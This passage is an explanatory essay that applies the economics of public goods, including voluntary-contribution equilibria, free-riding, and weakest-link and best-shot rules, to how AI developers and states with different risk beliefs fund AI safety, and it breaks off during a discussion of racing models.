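# Voluntary provision of AI safety when actors value it differently

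## What does it mean to value AI safety differently?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The companies that build the most capable systems fund some of this work, as do governments and private donors. If it succeeds, everyone is safer, including those who gave nothing, so AI safety is what economists call a public good, like national defence or a stable climate. The actors who might pay for it disagree about how dangerous AI is, some by a factor of twenty or more, so they also disagree about how much protection is worth buying. The economics of public goods can help work out what such actors do when each decides alone, and whether the most worried end up paying while those who see little danger pay nothing.

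### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea of a public good its modern form in 1954. He described a good that everyone can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else, a property now called non-rivalry. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added a second test, non-excludability, which means that once the good exists, nobody can keep others from enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that a public good has both properties. A bowl of rice has neither. A film in a cinema is non-rival, but the owner can lock the door, which makes it a club good. Fish in the open sea are rival but non-excludable, since every catch leaves fewer fish and no one can bar other boats. A good's classification can change with technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could listen to analogue radio, but digital broadcasters can shut out people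 who do not pay.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) applies these tests to AI and separates the good itself from the tools that help produce it. A low risk of catastrophe is fully public, because nobody can exclude a firm or a country from a world in which AI does not fail badly. But many of the tools, including computing power, research funding and specialised talent, are rival and excludable. For example, an engineer who spends the week on one project cannot spend it on another.

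Published safety research comes closest to a pure public good. Once a laboratory publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, other laboratories can use it, and the first can still use it just as well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies two features of safety research that lead markets to underinvest: large spillovers to others and upfront fixed costs. If a company chooses not to publish a finding, the finding is still non-rival. It would therefore be an excludable public good under the definition in CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook unit that treats non-rivalry as the primary characteristic of public goods.

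Companies have a reason to withhold some safety findings, because work on safety often makes systems more capable too. Blomquist and colleagues place alignment research (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) and reliability improvements in this category, and worry that sharing them will speed up rivals. They consider shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and tools that detect harmful content easier to separate from capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a different result for capability findings in an idealised model. If every laboratory published them at once, none could pull ahead, and all would slow down. Gan concedes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals, so the worry about speeding up rivals still largely applies.

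Evaluations and standards are partly public goods. A written test for dangerous abilities costs almost nothing to copy, and a standard becomes more useful as it is more widely adopted. But running the test takes expert time and access to the model, and the developer controls that access.

Safeguards inside one firm's product are further from being a pure public good. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack belongs to the company, which can withhold the code from competitors and may win customers because the product is more reliable. But the filter also protects the attack's potential victims, who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the developer's accounts don't include the harm to victims.

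Restraint in development means going slower, or not building something at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes contributions of resources, such as volunteering for military service, from contributions that consist in holding back, such as polluting less. Restraint is of the second sort. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, drew a similar line early on with categories from the economist Scott Barrett. It classed the technical problem of controlling a very advanced AI as a "single best effort" good, which one capable country could supply for all, and the avoidance of a grab for its benefits as "mutual restraint". (For some measures the least careful actor sets the level of safety, whatever the others do.)

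Everyone shares the safety benefit when an AI company slows down, but that company alone gives up market share, which goes to its rivals. In Gan's calibration, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research spending would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe during that period from 75 percent to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so the estimated reduction is only as reliable as that scenario. The mechanism depends less on that number. Each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, and if one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

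### Belief, stake, cost and wealth

A valuation is what an actor would give up for a little more safety. For a measure against catastrophe, and an actor that simply weighs losses by their probability, it comes to this:

valuation = believed reduction in risk × stake

Suppose two developers would each lose $100 billion in a catastrophe. One puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent. Both expect a safety measure to cut the risk by a tenth. For the first developer, that is a reduction of 2 percentage points, worth $2 billion. For the second, it is 0.1 percentage points, worth $100 million. The first developer therefore values the measure twenty times as much as the second, even though both would lose the same amount in a catastrophe.

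The twentyfold gap depends on both actors expecting the measure to work equally well. A pessimist who puts the risk at 20 percent but expects the measure to remove only half a percent of that risk would also value it at $100 million. An actor may therefore place a low value on safety measures either because it thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely or because it expects the measures to do little. The term "low-risk believer" refers only to an actor whose valuation is low because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

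Actors also differ in which losses they count. A company may count only its own future profits, while a government may count losses to its citizens and a donor may count losses to everyone alive or yet to be born. A government that believes the risk is 1 percent and counts a loss of $2 trillion values the measure at $2 billion, as the worried developer does.

How much an actor values safety is separate from what it costs that actor to provide it, so two actors with identical valuations may behave quite differently. A developer can test its own model more cheaply than an outsider who must first negotiate access. A pause costs the market leader a great deal but costs nothing to a company with no advanced model.

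Differences in wealth are the easiest to mistake for differences in conviction. In *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) considers two people who value private consumption *X* and a public good *Y*. The first person's satisfaction is *XY*² and the second's is *XY*. For one more unit of the public good, the first would give up 2*X*/*Y* of private consumption and the second *X*/*Y*. If their private consumption is equal, the first will pay twice as much. If the second consumes twice as much as the first, both will pay the same, though the first still cares more about the public good. A large donation to safety research may therefore reflect either strong concern about safety or just the donor's wealth.

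### The efficient amount and the equilibrium

A group of actors who value AI safety differently should buy it until the sum of their marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. This is the Samuelson condition for a public good. A buyer of an ordinary good compares its price with their own benefit, but one unit of a public good serves everyone at the same time, so its cost should be compared with everyone's benefits added together.

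Suppose the example above had ten developers who believe the risk is low and one who is worried, each with a stake of $100 billion. Safety work comes in $600 million packages, and each package removes half as much risk as the one before.

| Package | Share of the original risk removed | Worth to the worried developer | Worth to the ten low-risk believers together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $2,000m | $1,000m | $3,000m |
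| Second | 5% | $1,000m | $500m | $1,500m |
| Third | 2.5% | $500m | $250m | $750m |
| Fourth | 1.25% | $250m | $125m | $375m |

The group should buy three packages, because the third is worth $750 million to its members and the fourth is worth less than it costs. The worried developer, looking only at its own benefit, would stop after two.

These sums depend on the actors' beliefs about the risk, which cannot all be right. If all eleven agreed that the risk was 1 percent, one package would be enough, and if they agreed on 20 percent, they should buy six. Three packages are efficient only given the actors' current beliefs. This makes AI safety a harder case than a park or a street light, where neighbours differ mainly in taste. Bergstrom adds that the efficient amount can also depend on who holds the money. In his example, it is three fifths of all resources when the two people have equal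 private consumption, and it moves towards two thirds or one half as one or the other gets the larger share.

The Nash equilibrium is the usual tool for predicting what separate actors will actually do. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines it as a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy yields the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people. If they split the bill, each gains 25. If one pays the whole bill, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each person is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium there is no station. Unequal valuations can change this result. If the station is worth 200 to one of the two, that person gains 50 by paying for all of it.

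### Free-riding and seeing no benefit

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider broadly, as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its cost. This makes every low-risk believer who pays nothing a free rider, even one who sincerely believes there is no danger. The same entry adds that if cleaner air costs people more than it is worth to them, it is not a collective good for them. This suggests a better, narrower definition for AI safety, in which free-riding means enjoying a public good one values while leaving the cost to others.

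In the example of the eleven developers, the same low-risk believer can free-ride on one package and honestly decline the next. An equal share of one package is about $55 million. The first package is worth $100 million to each low-risk believer, so one that refuses its share and hopes the others will pay is free-riding. The second is worth $50 million and the third $25 million, so a low-risk believer that refuses to pay $55 million for either honestly judges the price too high, though it might agree to a smaller share. An actor that puts the risk at zero sees no benefit in any package, so it is not free-riding when it refuses to pay.

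In all these cases, an outsider sees a contribution of zero. Asking the actors doesn't reliably reveal which case applies, since people who expect to pay according to their valuation have a reason to understate it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. A developer that plays down the risk may believe what it says or may be hoping that someone else will pay for safety.

Diagnosing a free rider problem is different from blaming an actor for free riding. When nobody contributes, the problem can exist without any free riders, because there is no public good for them to benefit from. Nobody can opt out of a public good, either. If governments impose a slower pace of development, an actor that believes the risk is low has to live with it too, even though by its own estimate it loses something and gains almost nothing.

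### How far expert opinion is spread

The example's figures of 1 and 20 percent are well within the range experts have stated publicly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero.

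Field's own survey illustrates opinion between these poles. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

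| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

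The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on the first statement is wide, but it is based on few responses. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a group of seven, and the industry averages fit a group of fourteen. Nine in ten of those invited did not answer, so self-selection could have biased the results in either direction, as Field acknowledges. A 3.57 on an agreement scale cannot be converted into a probability, so the survey does not show whether valuations differ by a factor of two or of two hundred. The respondents also generally do not set the budgets of companies or states.

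The answers show that people can doubt the risk and still support safety work. The two percentages add up to 120, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Of the three groups, industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

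## Who pays when each actor decides alone?

If one developer puts the risk at 20 percent and another at 1 percent, they value a safety measure very differently, but who pays for it also depends on what each expects the other to do. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models this problem for any number of actors who each choose a voluntary contribution. The results are now standard teaching in public economics, according to Andreoni and Kanbur's *Guest editor's introduction* (2007) to a journal issue marking the model's twentieth anniversary.

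### Budget, utility and best response

Each actor in the model has a fixed wealth *w*, which it divides between private spending *x* and a contribution *g* to the public good, so *x* + *g* = *w*. For an AI company, private spending might be data centres, sales staff or dividends. A contribution can be zero but not negative, because nobody can take back what others have given. If the others give *H* between them, the total is *G* = *g* + *H*. A dollar buys the same amount of the good whoever gives it.

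The actor's utility, the economist's measure of how well off it considers itself, depends only on *x* and *G*. The actor gets nothing extra from being the one who contributed. It takes *H* as given and chooses its best response, the contribution that maximizes its utility.

Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, make this choice easier to analyse by adding *H* to both sides of the budget:

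*x* + *G* = *w* + *H*

An actor with income *w* chooses the total spent on safety, *G*, as if it also had the amount *H* that the others have given, except that it can't choose a total below *H*. If it has 100 and the others have given 20, it acts as if it had 120 to divide between private spending and safety, with at least 20 going to safety.

The model assumes that an actor with more money would want more of both goods. Suppose it would put half of any extra income into each. If the others give 20 more, it wants the total to rise by 10, so it cuts its own contribution by 10. Others' contributions therefore replace part of its own, but the total still rises. Once an actor has cut its contribution to zero, it stays at zero however much more the others give, as *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) shows with diagrams for two actors.

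### The threshold for contributing

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that their model always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with one possible total and set of contributors. We can therefore use the model to predict who contributes, which we could not do if it had several equilibria.

Cornes and Hartley have a short proof that only one total can equal the sum of what the actors are willing to supply. The higher the total, the less each actor is willing to supply towards it. At the largest amount that any one actor would supply alone, the actors' contributions add up to at least the total. As the total rises from there, the sum of their contributions falls, so the two can be equal only once.

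An actor's standalone value is the amount it would contribute if nobody else contributed anything. Cornes and Hartley also define each actor's dropout value, the total contribution at which it stops contributing. An actor contributes only if the equilibrium total is below its dropout value.

At the dropout value, the actor still has its whole wealth to spend privately, and one more dollar of safety is worth exactly one dollar to it. The actor therefore contributes only if, before giving anything, it would value another dollar of safety at more than a dollar. Many non-contributors value safety, but not enough to meet this condition. For example, an actor that would gain 90 cents from another dollar of safety gives nothing, as does an actor that would gain nothing.

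When actors have the same preferences and differ only in wealth, the threshold for contributing is a level of wealth. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) show in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that everyone below this level gives nothing and everyone above it gives all of the excess. Contributors with 500 and 200 therefore have the same private spending.

### Without wealth effects, one actor pays everything

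In the simplest illustration, an actor's wealth does not affect its decision. Actors A, B and C each have utility *x* + *v* ln *G*, where *v* measures how much the actor values safety. The value of *v* is 60 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Three developers with equal stakes would have valuations in this ratio if they estimated the risk at 12, 6 and 2 percent and expected safety work to be equally effective.

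With this utility, another dollar of safety is worth *v*/*G* dollars to an actor. Each actor wants the total to reach its own *v*, where another dollar of safety is worth exactly one dollar to it, and won't pay for more. A therefore supplies 60. At that total, another dollar of safety is worth 50 cents to B and 17 cents to C, so neither gives anything.

To see why A and B don't share the bill, suppose A gave 40 and B gave 20. The total would still be 60, the amount A wants. But B could take back a dollar and lose safety it values at only 50 cents, and A would replace the missing dollar. B could repeat this until it was giving nothing.

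The efficient total is 100, because that is where the three actors' marginal benefits, 100/*G* in all, equal the cost of one dollar. The equilibrium falls 40 short. At a total of 60, another dollar of safety would be worth $1.67 to the group, but no single actor values it at more than a dollar. (All three would agree on 100 if A paid 60 cents of each dollar, B 30 cents and C 10 cents, which are their Lindahl prices.)

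B's exact valuation doesn't matter as long as it is below A's. If B's *v* were 59 instead of 30, the two would almost agree about the danger, but A would still pay the whole 60. If B's *v* were also 60, the total would stay at 60, but A and B could split it in any way. This example is slightly outside the original model's assumptions, since extra wealth doesn't make anyone want more safety. Peter Lee U's *Private-gift equilibria in the private provision of public goods* shows that the total is still unique under a weaker condition, that richer actors want more private consumption.

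In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson called this outcome the exploitation of the great by the small. By "great" he meant the party with the largest demand for the good. His dictionary entry *collective action* (Olson 2008) explains that once this party has bought the amount it wants, everyone with a lower demand gets the same amount free and has no reason to add to it. In the example, A pays the whole of the last dollar but receives 60 percent of its benefit. Olson found similarly lopsided burdens in military alliances, cartels and cities whose suburbs use their services.

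A small AI company can be "great" in this sense if it is worried enough, and a very large company can be "small".

### With wealth effects, a close second may join

Olson adds that the result is less extreme when income effects matter. Paying for safety leaves A poorer and less willing to pay more, while B has kept its money and can more easily afford to contribute. Whether B does contribute depends on how differently the two value safety.

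Suppose now that utility is (1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln *G*, where *a* is the weight an actor puts on safety. Each actor has a wealth of 100. One that was on its own would spend the share *a* of its wealth on safety. When others give *H*, the total it wants is *a*(100 + *H*), so its best response is

*g* = 100*a* − (1 − *a*)*H*

or zero if this is negative. Its standalone value is 100*a* and its dropout value is 100*a*/(1 − *a*). The table compares a wide gap between A and B with a narrow one.

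| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide gap:** weight on safety | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Standalone value | 50 | 30 | 10 | |
| Dropout value | 100 | 42.9 | 11.1 | |
| Contribution | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Narrow gap:** weight on safety | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Standalone value | 50 | 40 | 10 | |
| Dropout value | 100 | 66.7 | 11.1 | |
| Contribution | 42.9 | 14.3 | 0 | 57.1 |

With the wide gap, A's 50 is more than B's dropout value of 42.9, so A is the sole supplier. With the narrow gap, B's dropout value rises to 66.7, which is above A's 50, so B also contributes. Each contributor keeps (1 − *a*)/*a* times the new total, *G*, for private spending, so A keeps *G* and B keeps 1.5*G*. Their private spending and *G* add up to their joint wealth of 200, so 3.5*G* = 200 and *G* is 57.1.

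B joins whenever its dropout value is above A's standalone value. If *a* is A's weight, *b* is B's and their wealth is equal, this means

*b*/(1 − *b*) > *a*, or *b* > *a*/(1 + *a*)

If A's weight is 0.5, B contributes only when its own weight is more than one third. A campaign that tripled B's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 would therefore raise no money. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 would get B to contribute 14.3, but A would cut its own contribution by 7.1, so the total would rise by only half of what B gave.

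Making A more worried would instead concentrate the burden. If A's weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in the narrow-gap case, B's threshold would rise to 0.41 and B would drop out, even though its opinion of the risk had not changed. A would then contribute 70 alone, which is more than the two contributed together before.

Wealth can offset a difference in concern. In the wide-gap case, B would contribute if its wealth were above 117, and C if its wealth were above 450. The most worried actor may give nothing. Suppose a start-up has a wealth of 10 and puts a weight of 0.5 on safety, while a large company has a wealth of 1,000 and a weight of 0.1. The start-up would buy 5 units of safety if it were alone, but gives nothing once others supply 10. The company buys 100, so it is the only supplier, although it thinks the risk is lower.

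In the narrow-gap equilibrium, B also contributes, but A pays three times as much, even though each values another dollar of safety spending at exactly one dollar. C values it at 19 cents and pays nothing.

### In a large group, few contribute

Adding more actors with the same mix of views can lead the moderately worried ones to stop giving. Suppose the narrow-gap case had two actors of each type instead of one. The two A types, who are the most worried, would give 33.3 each, for a total of 66.7. This equals the B type's dropout value, so both B types would stop giving. With ten actors of each type, the A types would give 9.1 each, for a total of 90.9. However large the group became, the total would never pass 100, the A type's dropout value.

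In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. In the example, the fraction stops at one third because there are only three types and the most worried make up a third of the group. With a continuous spread of types, the most worried are a shrinking share of the population. Faias and colleagues explain that if people differ only in wealth, the richest are the last ones giving. Cornes and Hartley point out that a tiny share of a very large population can still be many people.

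Andreoni considered this a reason to doubt the model. Charities have far more donors than it predicts, and he concluded that a realistic account needs other motives for giving. He later named National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as organisations that the pure model is unlikely to describe. The objection is weaker for the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because the model's results for small groups don't depend on the large-economy limit. It is stronger for the general public, where the model would predict almost no small donors to AI safety.

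### What sole supply depends on

All these results assume that safety is a pure public good. If safety work also attracts customers to the developer doing it, B may pay for some even when A has supplied plenty. The results also assume that total safety is the sum of everyone's contributions. If the least careful developer instead determines how safe everyone is, A can't make up for B's neglect, however much it spends.

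Who pays also depends on what a unit of safety costs each actor. In the example without wealth effects, suppose it costs A $3 and everyone else $1. A would then stop contributing once the total reached 20, while B would still want 30. B therefore becomes the sole supplier, although A values safety twice as much. The actor with the highest valuation per dollar of cost pays. A very worried outside organisation that has to negotiate access to every model may therefore contribute nothing to testing, while a less worried developer pays for it.

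When each actor decides alone, being better at safety work can leave an actor worse off. Cornes and Hartley consider two actors with the same preferences and an income of 1 each, where utility is private consumption times the public good. The first actor's unit cost of supplying the good is 1. The second supplies all of it if its own unit cost is 0.5 or less, and none if its unit cost is 2 or more. The second actor's utility is 0.5 at a unit cost of 0.5, falls to 0.44 at 1, and rises back to 0.5 at 2. Between 1 and 2, it gains from being less efficient because the first actor takes over more of the work. A developer that foresees this has a reason not to get too good at safety testing.

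The model also assumes that everyone chooses once, at the same time. Ley describes a sequential version in which a leader commits to a contribution and a follower responds. In the example without wealth effects, if A could commit to giving nothing, B would supply 30. Halving the total from 60 to 30 would reduce A's benefit by 60 ln 2, or about 42, but save A its contribution of 60. A would therefore prefer to commit to nothing, and the group would have half as much safety as under simultaneous choice.

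This works only if B believes the commitment. At a total of 30, another dollar of safety is worth two dollars to A, so B will expect A to give in and contribute. With this utility, A also prefers supplying the good itself to waiting if its valuation is more than about 2.7 times B's, because B alone would provide too little safety. When valuations differ twentyfold, as they do between the two developers, the more worried developer would pay even if it could commit to paying nothing.

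The last assumption is that the actors know one another's valuations. Suppose A, with a *v* of 60, can't tell whether B's *v* is 30 or 90 and thinks each equally likely. If A knew, it would give 60 when B's *v* is 30 and nothing when it is 90. Because it doesn't know, it gives 45. At that level, another dollar from A is worth $1.33 to it if B's *v* is 30, since B then gives nothing, and 67 cents if B's *v* is 90, since B then raises the total to 90. The average is one dollar, which is what the dollar costs A. If B's *v* turns out to be 30, the total is 45 instead of 60, because A gave less on the chance that B would contribute.

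Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, studied a related case in which each actor knows its own income but only how likely each possible income is for the others. They proved that there is still exactly one equilibrium for a class of utility functions in which an actor needs to forecast only the average contribution of others. Each actor again has an income cut-off below which it gives nothing.

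They also found that riskier incomes can raise or lower total giving, depending on how contributions increase with income. Riskier incomes reduce average giving if each extra dollar of income adds less to an actor's contribution than the one before, and raise it if each adds more. The effect was tiny in their example, where two actors each had an income of 1.5. Replacing that certain income with an equal chance of 1 or 2 changed the average contribution from 0.5 to between 0.4985 and 0.5017, depending on the utility function.

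Uncertainty about income is only partly comparable to the uncertainty in AI safety, where actors mainly don't know how dangerous AI is. Unlike income, the danger is the same for everyone, so if a well-informed developer spends heavily on safety, others may raise their own estimates of the danger. Barbieri and Malueg leave out this signalling, though they note that separate research on leadership in giving relies on it. Signalling could counteract free-riding, because a large contribution by A would make B more worried as well as giving B something to free-ride on.

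### What the model predicts for labs and states

Among AI companies with similar wealth and costs, the model predicts that only the one or two most worried companies would pay for safety work that is a pure public good. Total spending would be too low even by the companies' own valuations.

The prediction changes when states are among the actors, because they have far more money and usually count more losses. A government that puts the risk at 1 percent and counts $4 trillion in potential losses values a safety measure twice as much as a developer that puts the risk at 20 percent and counts $100 billion. With equal costs and no wealth effects, that government would pay for all of the safety, even though the developer considers the risk far higher. For the same reason, the states most likely to pay are the largest and richest ones, unless their governments see almost no danger.

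Moving money between actors would not necessarily raise the total. In the narrow-gap case, a small transfer from B to A would leave the total at 57.1, because A would increase its contribution by exactly as much as B reduced its own. Andreoni and Kanbur list a similar result in which a government taxes contributors to fund more of the good, and they cut their voluntary giving by the full amount of the tax.

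The model can't explain why a company of ordinary wealth that thinks the risk is low would spend anything on safety, so a company that does must have another motive or get some private benefit. It may be partly making up for harm it causes. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen 2007) studies donations of this kind, such as buying carbon offsets, and finds that the average donation doesn't fall to zero as the economy grows. An AI developer resembles a polluter if its own products add to the risk.

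The basic model leaves out the effects of private spending on others. In the model, B keeps whatever it doesn't give to safety, and A is no worse off for how B spends it. But an AI developer that saves on safety may spend the money on building more powerful systems, and A would then be paying to reduce a risk that B is increasing.

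## What if safety depends on the least careful developer?

In the examples so far, a dollar from A has protected everyone as much as a dollar from B, so worried actors could make up for unworried ones by spending more. Contributions to some safety measures don't add up this way. If three companies hold equally dangerous models and one leaves its model unguarded, a thief will take that one, however much the other two spent on guarding theirs.

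### Three ways to combine efforts

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining separate efforts into one level of a public good. Under summation, the level is the total of all efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest effort, so any one member can hold the level down, as a weak link does in a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest effort, as when the whole community benefits if any member wins a single prize.

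In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. The system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* combines the actors' efforts. An actor that values a working system at *v* and exerts effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit has a payoff of *P*(*F*)*v* − *cx*. Under summation, the actor with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* determines how reliable the system is, and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the actor with the lowest ratio determines it.

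The table applies the three rules to A, B and C from the example without wealth effects. Their valuations are 60, 30 and 10, and they pay $1 per unit.

| Rule | Supplied by A, B, C | Level of safety | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Weakest-link (best equilibrium) | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 33.3 |
| Best-shot | 60, 0, 0 or 0, 30, 0 | 60 or 30 | 100 |

Under the weakest-link rule, C won't go above 10, because another dollar of safety would then be worth less than a dollar to it. If A supplied 60, the level would stay at 10 and A would have wasted 50. The group may not even reach 10. If everyone expects a common level of 4, nobody gains by supplying 5 alone, so 4 is also an equilibrium. Varian shows that two actors who move in turn always reach the best equilibrium, because the second will match the first up to its own limit. A could likewise lead this group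 to 10 by going first, but no higher.

Uncertainty about the least careful actor lowers the level of safety further. Suppose A supplies plenty, and B thinks C is equally likely to supply 10 or 60. Anything B supplies above 10 has only a one-half chance of raising the level, so B supplies 15. If C supplies 10, B has wasted 5. If C supplies 60, B is the weakest link, and the level is 15 instead of the 30 B would have chosen had it known. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link game in which each actor knows only its own costs. They find several equilibria, and even the best one is inefficient.

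The best-shot rule has a different problem, because only the largest effort counts. When B supplies 30, A would like more safety, but adding 30 of its own would leave the level at 30. A would have to pay for all 60 itself, and the extra safety is worth only about 42 to it, so it supplies nothing and relies on B. C could not be the sole supplier, because raising safety from C's 10 to 60 is worth 108 to A, so A would supply the 60 itself.

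Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, where the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio makes the effort, so he leaves out the equilibrium in which B makes it. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) find a similar possibility in a contest between groups. Under a best-shot rule, the members who value winning most may free-ride completely on a member who values it less.

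Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under best-shot than under either. In the example, the weakest-link rule does worse than summation, reaching 30 percent of the efficient level instead of 60 percent, because the three actors value safety differently. If each had a valuation of 33.3, summation would produce only a third of the efficient 100, while under the weakest-link rule all three would supply the efficient 33.3. Varian likewise found that the equilibrium and the optimum coincide in a weakest-link group of identical actors, whatever its size.

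In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory with participants who moved in turn. As predicted, free-riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under best-shot. This is encouraging for weakest-link goods, but a group that free-rides less can still settle on a low level of the good if one member wants little of it.

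### Which rule fits which part of AI safety

Published research mostly follows summation. One laboratory's method for detecting deception and another's test for dangerous abilities are more useful together than either is alone. When several teams pursue the same breakthrough, research is closer to best-shot, because a second copy of the solution adds nothing. AI Impacts put the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI in this category. If that is right, a moderately worried developer with a respectable research programme could lead a more worried one to fund nothing, as B does to A.

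Restraint is close to a weakest-link public good. If the danger comes from the most capable system anyone has built, it depends on the developer who held back least, and the others' caution doesn't reduce it.

Security against theft is also close to a weakest-link problem. Chowdhury and Topolyan model a group of defenders that is only as strong as its weakest member, facing attackers who need only one success. This fits AI companies less closely because their AI models aren't equally worth stealing. A thief gains little from a badly guarded company whose model is years out of date, so the weakest link that matters is the least secure company near the frontier.

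Many measures fall between the pure cases. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* describes a family of rules that rank contributions from smallest to largest and weight each one. Summation gives every contribution a weight of one, and weakest-link gives all the weight to the smallest. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) shows that "weaker-link" goods, a smoother version of these in-between cases, have a single equilibrium.

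Suppose the smallest effort counts in full and the other two count half. A is again the only supplier, and its effort of 60 produces 30 units of safety. A remains the only supplier as long as more than a sixth of its effort counts. At a sixth, its effort produces only 10 units, the level C would have accepted anyway. C's lack of concern therefore determines the outcome only when a safety measure is very close to weakest-link.

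Varian finds that adding developers makes a summation system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, if the newcomers come from the same mix as the existing developers. Each newcomer might be the most willing to contribute to safety, which helps only under summation, or the least willing, which hurts only under weakest-link.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Restraint can fail even when nobody is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgment, the step happens more often than it should. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

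The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) describes a group of five people who can each release a new technology. Four decide it is too dangerous, but the fifth disagrees and releases it. Someone is more likely to make this mistake in a larger group. If each person has an independent 10 percent chance of judging a harmful technology safe, the chance of a release is 41 percent with five people and 65 percent with ten.

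The unilateralist's curse is a weakest-link problem that depends on beliefs instead of effort. A technology stays unreleased only if every developer holds back, so the one that sees the least danger decides for all of them. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a developer that is alone in thinking a release is safe has some evidence that it has underestimated the danger.

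Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage acting alone in such situations. Whether conformity helps A, B and C depends on the combination rule. If they have equal stakes, their valuations correspond to risk estimates of 12, 6 and 2 percent. If all three adopted the average of 6.7 percent, each would value safety at 33.3. Under the weakest-link rule, safety could then rise from 10 to 33.3, the efficient level. Under summation, it would fall from 60 to 33.3, because A would be less worried and spend less. Conformity could therefore improve restraint but reduce funding for research.

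*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, pointing out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support it. The 2017 blog post suggests that people may already conform by instinct, so adding a conscious rule could go too far. The curse also applies only when people honestly disagree about a shared question. A developer that releases a dangerous system because it ignores other people's losses hasn't misjudged anything, and averaging risk estimates won't change its incentives.

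### Stopping together

In two models from 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study firms' restraint during a technology race. In both models, each of two firms earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, depends only on the more advanced firm, and both firms agree on how large it is.

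In the first model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each advance at a constant speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both have stopped. Going further raises a firm's profits at some proportional rate but puts all its future profits at risk. Once the hazard exceeds that rate, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would lose ground to its rival while the danger continued.

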